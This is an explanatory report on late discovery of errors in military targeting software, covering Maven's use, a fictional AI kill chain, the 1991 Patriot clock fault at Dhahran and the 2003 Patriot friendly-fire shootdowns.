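# Late discovery of machine errors in military targeting, and why the harm may be irreversible

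## How targeting systems choose targets, and how their mistakes come to light

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon to it and check the result. Computers have been part of this process for decades, and some air-defence systems of the 1980s could already fire on incoming aircraft by themselves when their crews allowed it. Today software also sorts sensor data, proposes and ranks targets, and recommends which aircraft or battery should strike. Like all software, it has faults, and some go uncorrected for weeks or years. During that time, people who were never lawful targets may die. How long a fault lasts depends partly on how the system chooses targets and partly on who can see that a target was wrong.

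The number of attacks that pass through such software has grown quickly. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS, credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps opened it to all its commands in October. These figures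 measure use of the platform. They don't show how many of the 13,000 targets were proposed by a machine and how many were on lists that people had drawn up years earlier.

### One target, from sensor to strike

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) divides targeting by the time available. In deliberate targeting, staff identify and locate the target while they plan, often days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations or within 24 hours of the attack. The US doctrine manual *JP 3-60* (2018) lists the steps of dynamic targeting as find, fix (pin down the location), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval) and engage, followed by an assessment. Both kinds of targeting can draw on a target database, the official record of sites and people that forces may attack and how each is classified. Forces also keep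 a no-strike list of places they must not attack.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, uses the story of a fictional man called Christo to show the steps of AI targeting in order. Airwars wrote the story to show where targeting software can fail, so it assumes near-worst-case conditions, but advanced militaries already use the technology it describes, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

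Algorithms first scan satellite pictures for changes and in one month flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws a virtual fence around the building and logs every phone that crosses it. Software intercepts and translates a text message sent from one of these phones, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift can't read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

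Registration records then link the phone to Christo, aged 30. Another program has already given him a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his calls, his social media contacts and camera sightings near a military base. Seven is the threshold at which the system classifies someone as a member of the opposing army. The rules require a person to confirm the score. The analyst has three minutes, looks at part of the evidence and confirms the score. Command gives its approval and sends a drone. The drone's image recognition software labels four figures who are loading crates as men of military age, based on their size and gait. The analyst urges a strike before the trucks leave.

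People make several decisions in this story, each about something that software has already interpreted. If the text message was actually about a fishing boat, the first mistake is a mistranslation. The later score and drone labels look like confirmation, but neither tests the translation.

Maven is fairly representative of how current systems handle the attack itself. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, image recognition draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user selects the target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effects, all in one interface. One US command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 soldiers with Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war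 of 2003. This reduction in staff also leaves far fewer people who might notice something odd.

In the last step, battle damage assessment, the military checks what the attack hit and what effect it had. If the attack has not achieved its purpose, staff plan another or try a different method. Klare writes that Maven can review the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, and the cycle starts again.

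### Decision support and autonomous weapons

As the US military describes its use, Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets for people who approve the attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, similarly describes a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets its target parameters in advance.

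According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It also depends on who picks the targets. Attackers who single out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but a weapon falls within the definition if attackers specify only a class of objects and the weapon finds and attacks members of that class.

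A single system can have both automatic and manual modes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and Aegis, two American air-defence systems, could engage missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched that function on. In manual mode, a person decides when to fire. This difference matters for discovering errors because each approval is a chance to notice that something is wrong. That chance may be poor, as it was for the analyst with three minutes and a message in an unfamiliar dialect.

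### Where a fault can sit

A machine error is a wrong output caused by a targeting system's code, learned model or stored data. Because the cause is inside the system, the error can recur whenever the same conditions do. A latent fault is a defect in a system in use that nobody has yet acted on. Neither term clears people of blame, because the fault can usually be traced to someone who wrote the code, chose the training pictures or neglected the record.

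The fault can sit in any of three places:

- In the code: in March 2003 the classification routines of a US Patriot battery labelled a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew shot it down, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts.
- In the learned model, meaning the patterns that a program has extracted from examples: a model that identifies fighters by their movements may flag a civilian who travels the same routes.
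- In the data: the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, mentions a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use, which an outdated record would still mark as military.

Engineers can, at least in principle, trace a fault in code to particular lines and reproduce it. They can seldom trace a fault in a learned model to particular lines, so they have to infer it from a pattern of wrong answers. Bad data can produce a wrong answer even when the code and the model both work as designed. This may have happened before the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to Klare, a preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps did not show the building's conversion to civilian use.

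A false positive is a person or object that the system wrongly marks as a target. A false negative is a real target that the system fails to mark. A wrongful strike is an attack on a person or object that a human or machine has wrongly classified as a lawful target. The term doesn't imply that the attack was illegal.

When fighters are a small share of a population, a targeting system with a low false positive rate can still flag more civilians than fighters. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 200 of them fighters, a system that flags 90% of the fighters and 2% of everyone else would flag 180 fighters and 196 civilians. Its maker could truthfully say that it clears 98% of civilians, even though more than half of the people on its list would be civilians.

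### Who can find an error, and what they can see

Testing or an operator who has doubts can catch an error before an attack, but damage assessment, civilian complaints and outside investigations normally begin only afterward.

Testers know the right answers, an advantage nobody has later. If they have labelled every picture in the test set, they can count both false identifications and missed targets, but not errors under conditions they left out. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, wrote that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited data on which developers build and verify such systems. Engineers call a difference between training data and conditions of use "distribution shift". The UN group's draft therefore asks for realistic simulations, and the ICRC wants to keep a requirement to test in "realistic and variable" environments. Even a very good test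 can't catch a database record that later goes out of date.

An operator can know things that the sensors don't supply, such as that it is market day or that a word has a second meaning in the local dialect. But operators mostly judge what the screen shows them, and they may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should make them doubt it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's study of the 2003 Patriot incidents, concluded that people are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervising automated systems. Even an alert operator who rejects a strange suggestion prevents only one mistake, and may have no way of knowing that colleagues elsewhere are seeing the same thing.

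Damage assessment, as Tollast and colleagues describe it, mainly checks whether an operation achieved the desired effect, so that commanders know whether to repeat it. It can fail to catch a mistake the operator missed, because a collapsed roof can look like success whether a command post or a family was underneath. To expose a false positive, someone has to verify who or what the weapon hit. Aerial video may be enough to do this for a tank in a field, but often not for people inside a house.

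Survivors and neighbours often know who was in the house, but they are much less likely to know whether a program proposed it as a target. Their complaint therefore reaches the armed forces as a report of harm, and somebody inside has to trace it back to a fault. That takes a surviving witness, a channel for the complaint and an office with enough staff to investigate. Tollast and colleagues point to the Pentagon's decision to cut its civilian-protection offices. They also quote a British defence official who says that damage assessment is now "instantaneous on social media". Pictures from the ground can thus reach a minister quickly even where no complaints office exists, but they don't show how a house got onto a target list.

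Outside investigators, such as journalists and casualty recorders, can compare many strikes and find a pattern that no single family or operator could see, though they rarely have the military's own records. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia around December 2017, when Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven software, introduced image recognition there. Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the minimum count of civilian dead rose from 25 in the two years before to 79 in the two years after. The number of strikes also rose, from 64 to 153, so the minimum deaths per strike increased from about 0.39 to 0.52.

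The increase is real, but it doesn't show what effect the software had. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously had to meet a standard of near certainty. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and according to the investigation, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample of cases.

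### The three parts of discovery delay

Discovery delay is the time from a fault's entry into use until someone corrects it. It is a sum:

$$D = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{fix}}$$

The time to notice ends when somebody recognises that the system's output is wrong. The time to report runs from then until someone with the authority to change the system learns of the error. The time to fix ends only when the correction is in use everywhere the fault was. For software with 100,000 users, that may be some time after an engineer writes the correction.

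For code or a learned model, the delay before discovery starts when the faulty version enters service. For data, it can start later, because a record that is correct when an analyst enters it can become wrong years afterward, for example when a garrison moves out, even if no one has changed anything in the computer.

Someone can know of a fault for years while it remains in use, because noticing it ends only the first part of the delay. An analyst may see that a building on the target list is now a clinic and correct one file, while the list draws on another. A manufacturer may know about a bug but schedule the repair for the next release. An operator may mention a strange classification to a superior who doesn't know which office maintains the model. People on the street can also see that the building is a clinic without knowing that the database is wrong, because they have never seen it.

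The UN group's draft addresses the reporting part, saying that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. The draft isn't binding, and it covers only autonomous weapons, which excludes software like Maven when people approve each attack. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. But Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of opposition from the United States and Russia.

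The damage caused by a delay in correcting an error depends on the rate of attack. Over the first 38 days in Iran, attacks averaged about 2,400 targets a week. At that pace, a fault that affected one target in a hundred and took a week to correct would affect about 24 targets.

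## The Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, 1991

On the evening of 25 February 1991, in the last week of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a converted warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where more than 100 American soldiers were living. It killed 28 of them and wounded 97. According to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to the US Army's official history, this was the worst single loss for US forces in the war. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the air base nearby, but it never fired because a clock fault made its radar search the wrong part of the sky. The Army had known of the fault for two weeks, but its corrected software did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

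The failure at Dhahran was a false negative. In 2003 there were also false positives, when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Few other faults in targeting systems are documented with such exact calculations and such a complete set of dates.

### The arithmetic of the clock

The main account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor. GAO staff examined the programs themselves and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations.

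Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2. They expected a battery to run for a few hours at one site and then move before the enemy found it. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place for long periods and faced Scuds flying more than twice as fast.

The radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and sets a "range gate", a limited area around that position. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud and can track and engage it. The system filters out everything outside the gate, so it misses the Scud if the gate is in the wrong place.

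The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. To get seconds, the computer had to multiply this count by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its digits repeat forever:

$$0.1 = 0.00011001100110011\ldots_2$$

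The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits, so the remaining digits were lost. GAO's figures match a stored value of 838,860/8,388,608, which is about 0.000000095 less than one tenth. Each tick of the clock therefore came out about 95 billionths of a second short. After $T$ hours of running, the error was

$$36{,}000\,T \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.00343\,T \text{ seconds.}$$

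To turn this into a distance, multiply by the missile's speed. GAO's distances imply about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

GAO reported all of these figures except the 250%, which follows from them by proportion. Army officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, because the missile was then outside the gate. At 100 hours the shift was 250%, five times that limit.

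The Scud speed in the report's text doesn't match its table. The text gives 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift at 100 hours about 575 metres. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony by a GAO director two months after the report, gave the speed of Iraq's modified Scud as 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second (roughly 1,980 to 2,190 metres per second), which agrees with the table.

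An error of a third of a second in four days is about one part in a million, which would be harmless in most clocks. It mattered here because the target travelled two kilometres every second. The simple remedy was to restart the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

### Fifteen days in February

US commanders had portable data recorders but decided not to use them because they believed the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Huntsville, Alabama, that maintained the software, received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours of continuous running.

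Officials there thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other users didn't run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but they never used the Israeli data to work out when a battery would stop tracking Scuds altogether. One line of arithmetic would have been enough, since the shift grows in proportion to time and a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20.

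In a message to Patriot users on 21 February, the office warned that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said that new software was on its way. It didn't say how long "very long" was. According to GAO, officials saw no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

Iraq launched the Scud at 8:23 p.m. on 25 February. By then Alpha Battery, the unit at the air base, had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew must have last started it by the afternoon of 21 February, the day of the message. It would have passed the 20-hour limit by about midday on the 22nd. The battery was therefore on and staffed for more than three days while unable to track a Scud. A 90-second restart would have fixed the problem for most of a day.

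The corrected software arrived on 26 February. Army officials put the delay down to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

The three parts of the discovery delay were very unequal:

- **Noticing** took at least five months. The first Patriot battery reached Dhahran in mid-August 1990, and the Israeli data can't be older than late January, when Patriots became operational in Israel. The fault itself may be older still. GAO doesn't date the clock routine, but the Army had first deployed Patriots in Germany in 1985.
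- **Reporting** took three weeks at most and possibly only two days. The earliest Israeli recording in the Army's list of its evidence dates from 9 February, though the warning may have come from other data.
- **Fixing** took 15 days, five to write and release the new software and ten to get it to Dhahran.

The long delay in noticing the error is less damning because Iraq fired no Scuds at Saudi Arabia until January, so the error could not have caused a miss there before then. The ten days spent transporting the corrected software are harder to excuse. A message telling crews to restart the system every eight hours could have reached them much faster, and would have been an adequate repair until the new version arrived.

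Visible faults got a much quicker response. On 25 January three Patriot missiles dived into the ground in Tel Aviv. *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol, 1992) attributed the dives to software errors. The batteries in Israel switched from automatic to semi-automatic operation the next day. Crews had no such sign of the clock fault. A battery whose clock had drifted too far didn't fire, but a working battery also held its fire when a Scud was heading for the sea or empty desert.

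Officials were slow to recognize the error even after the deaths. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service study, collects dated official statements. On 13 March 1991, Major General Richard Beltson told a House committee that, as far as the Army could tell, "about the only problem with the Patriot was the generator". In July, the Defense Department's interim report on the war acknowledged that software problems had apparently kept the battery from detecting the missile.

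### How the success rate fell

With a correct clock, Alpha Battery could have tracked the Scud and fired at it. Its chance of destroying the warhead would have depended on how well Patriots worked against Scuds, and official estimates of that changed several times in little more than a year.

At first, US officials claimed near-perfect results for the Patriot. On 30 January 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander, said that Patriots had destroyed all 33 of the Scuds they had fired at. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that the count was 41 out of 42. The Project Office had received the Israeli warning four days earlier. In March the Army claimed 45 out of 47, or 96%, in a paper for Congress.

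Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, report that the overall figure fell to 69% in May 1991 and 59% in April 1992, which was still the official figure when they wrote. In December 1991 the Army claimed more than 80% in Saudi Arabia and more than 50% in Israel. Major General Jay Garner cut these claims to 70% and 40% at a House hearing the following April, as TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reported.

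These percentages include Scuds that a Patriot supposedly knocked off course without destroying the warhead. For destroyed warheads alone, the Army's revised figure was 52%, and it had high confidence in only 25%, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*. The deputy project manager told GAO that "high confidence" meant only that the Army was more confident about these engagements than about the others.

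GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) examined the evidence behind the Army's high-confidence cases, which made up 25% of engagements. It found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements, or roughly four Scuds, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it or radar data showing the Scud slowing dramatically amid debris. The evidence for the other 16% was weaker, such as computer data indicating an intercept together with no report of damage on the ground. GAO concluded that nobody could know the true rate of warhead destruction, because the Army hadn't collected the data.

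### What the missing recordings would have shown

*Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) reports that digital recorders ran in only three of about 47 engagements. In the others, operators could preserve the radar data only by pressing a button for a printout while under attack. Hildreth found printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills the Army claimed. The printouts showed in just one case that the Patriot had detonated on its target.

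The system itself gave crews a "probable kill" signal. The Patriot was built to explode near a Scud and spray it with fragments, so an explosion looked like a hit whether or not the fragments reached anything. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance and the computer would still record a probable kill. Iraq's modified Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war were fired at debris or false targets.

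The Army therefore looked for evidence on the ground, and much of it was poor. Davis described a draft report based on the work of one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there. He always reached the sites days or weeks after the engagements, when crews had often filled the craters and removed the debris. The report counted a warhead as destroyed by a Patriot unless someone found warhead damage, although some units had never looked for any. The supposed disabled warhead in one photograph was a fuel tank.

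The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that staff in the United States had compiled largely from telephone calls. Several times, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer responsible said he had kept the spreadsheet to follow events and never meant it as an analysis of performance.

### The Army's defence

Garner told the House committee that the Army knew the Patriot had been an operational success but had no scientific proof. He said the Army had collected data as well as it could in a war rather than on a test range. This explanation has some merit. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Army had only three of the improved missiles designed to destroy a ballistic missile's warhead, and Davis credited it and its contractors with overcoming "significant obstacles" to deploy a defence at all. An Army spokesman told the press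 that the team had gone back to the raw data on every shot for the revised study, but it could not recover data that had never been recorded.

Robert Stein, a Raytheon manager quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, pointed to the outcome of the war, in which the coalition held together and Israel stayed out. Postol, the Patriot's best-known critic, agreed that the missile had been a great psychological and political success. That success doesn't show how many warheads it hit, because a defence can reassure people even if it doesn't work.

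Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, made a better argument that Patriots had hit Scuds. He told the committee that a Scud warhead carried enough explosive to demolish almost any house and that almost 50 Scuds had been fired into each area, so something must have prevented catastrophic damage. But some Scuds were duds that no Patriot had engaged, and many others fell in the desert or the sea.

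The only other large body of evidence was television footage. Lewis and Postol analysed 33 intercept attempts from 18 engagements and found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) rejected such footage as a basis for counting hits or misses, partly because the missiles' relative position could change by up to 70 metres between images. GAO relied on expert opinion for this and did not do its own technical review of the videos. Lewis and Postol replied that the average miss distance in the clear misses was about ten times this uncertainty. Sullivan and colleagues, who had served on an American Physical Society panel on the dispute, later found the technical objections to the videos "largely wanting".

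Israeli officials also disputed the Army's figures. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, its chief of staff, both said in 1993 that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Taken together, these criticisms make the official 59% very hard to believe, although they don't establish a reliable figure to replace it.

The clock fault explains why Alpha Battery didn't fire, but it doesn't show that a working clock would have saved the soldiers at Dhahran. If the Patriot's true success rate was anywhere near 9%, or even 25%, a battery with a perfect clock would probably have failed to stop the Scud too.

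## Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003

Between the 1991 war and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Pentagon spent about $3 billion on the Patriot's missiles and tracking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The upgraded batteries seem to have done far better against Iraqi missiles than the one at Dhahran. But within eleven days they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and locked a radar on a third aircraft. The Army already had test results showing the system could misclassify what it detected.

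### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend, at about 17,900 feet, when a US Patriot missile hit it, instantly killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The fullest official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry that had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and British and American witness statements.

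The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, got no reply and fired. Their rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence.

The Patriot's computer classifies an object by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The program did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong for Kuwait.

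The electronic challenge is part of identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station transmits a signal, and a transponder in the aircraft automatically answers with a code. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission.

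The computer also counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The crew's unanswered challenge only weakly confirmed the computer's classification, which had already taken the lack of a reply into account, and an aircraft with a broken transponder would not have replied either.

Another source might have corrected the error, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the missing data link also cut the crew off from identifications made by others, such as radar aircraft. They therefore had to rely on Mode 4 alone to identify friendly aircraft.

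Accounts differ on how long the crew had to question the symbol. The British inquiry put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The British figure is probably the better guide to the whole decision, since the inquiry examined this one case and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. In a minute the crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the classification.

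The inquiry judged that the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, blamed the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM's investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The British explanation is more convincing. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch, but transponders fail, and a defence that can mistake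 a descending aircraft that sends no reply for a missile will eventually hit a friendly one.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot battery locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired first, with an anti-radiation (radar-seeking) missile that damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the attackers had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. The board didn't explain why the radar had locked on, and noted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the three incidents.

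On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad, as it flew back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, died. Early reports conflicted over whether Iraqi or friendly fire had brought him down, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*, and CENTCOM took at least five days to point publicly to a Patriot.

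NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describes the investigation summary that CENTCOM released the following year. Two Patriot batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile. A command centre ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to launch status, and two interceptors launched. Staff had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but the summary didn't explain how, or why both batteries had made the same mistake.

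Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode, but the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was supposed to give people time to check a target again before firing.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or didn't remember, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that uses its own seeker to find the target and destroys it by collision. With no ballistic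 missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18.

Hawley's account differs somewhat from the official summary, which describes a misidentified aircraft and a staff who believed they had to launch quickly. Hawley describes a false track, an aircraft that happened to be nearby, and no intention to fire yet. His account is hard to dismiss because he had access to the Army's investigation reports, but the public evidence doesn't settle which version is correct. If he is right, tighter criteria for recognising aircraft would not have saved White, and the two batteries' matching reports were poor confirmation, since the same interference could have misled both.

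### Why the first loss did not prevent the second

Unlike most wrongful strikes, the loss of the Tornado came to light quickly, because the aircraft belonged to an ally who knew its route and had its data recorder. Commanders responded within days by putting the launchers on standby. This measure failed because it left the automatic mode on, so whether the launchers fired depended on a single order, "ready". The director used the order to mean "prepare", but it caused the machine to fire.

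Commanders also had to act before anyone had fully diagnosed the problem. The two shoot-downs were ten days apart, and the British summary did not appear until May 2004. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional review of the Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stopped using the system until it knew why the missiles were hitting aircraft.

That would have carried a serious risk, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. Using observations from other sensors, the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

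Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the airspace. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so commanders could probably have imposed a narrower restriction, barring crews from firing on supposed anti-radiation missiles, with little loss of protection. This wouldn't have protected White, because the computer had reported a ballistic missile. Switching to semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, might have saved him. Hawley accepts the objection that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step.

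### What the Army knew before the war

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Its designers built it to fight a nuclear war at the edge of space, where mistaking a friendly aircraft for a target was of little concern. The Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace. Hawley took part in studies of the system before the Army fielded it in 1984, and those studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

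In 1991, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Scuds. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war very pleased with the Patriot and relied on automatic mode more. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious. He says he "got nowhere". After the 2003 shoot-downs, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his paper had predicted everything.

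Hawley is judging his own forecast. His 2007 report is stronger evidence because it draws on test reports and the Army's classified inquiries. According to the report, the Patriot had misclassified objects in the air during a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the findings did not reach training or operating procedures. Hawley doesn't say whether any test involved a descending aircraft with a failed transponder, so although the Army knew that classification was unreliable, it may not have seen the exact failure that killed the Tornado's crew.

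The problem went uncorrected mostly for organisational reasons. Developers kept looking for a technical solution and assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes in the meantime. Nobody tested that assumption. When trials showed operators struggling, officials tended to dismiss this as a training problem to fix later, and mostly never fixed it. Meanwhile, the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews. Operators could go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

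Hawley found another obstacle in how the Army handles test results. Programme managers must produce a plan to correct equipment faults, and an independent evaluator tracks their progress. The evaluator can also report faults in training or procedures to the responsible commands, but they don't have to reply. If the Army expected operators to catch a classification error, it could therefore end up with no one responsible for fixing it.

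The Defense Science Board found the same pattern with the transponders' Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board said it was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

People had noticed the fault years before the war. Reports of it reached developers but not the crews, and the repair was still incomplete when the Tornado took off.

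By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days within reach of some 60 Patriot units. Even a rare error was dangerous because the system had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Two were shot down, or about one per 20,500 sorties. But US units fired on only 11 occasions. Nine of those engagements were against ballistic missiles and two brought down friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong.

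### What changed afterward

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. This ended Patriot launches for the rest of the campaign. Getting approval can take longer than the time available to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile, so the rule might have led to deaths if Iraq had launched more of them. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

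The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

The head of Britain's Strike Command called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that would work in all types of failure. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, improving data links between air-defence systems and giving Patriot operators more control.

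The Army wrote new software to address many of the problems from 2003 and added a coordination centre at battalion level, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. In the 2006 operational test, simulated friendly-fire losses and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The test team came under heavy pressure to support releasing the software anyway, with a promise of fixes later.

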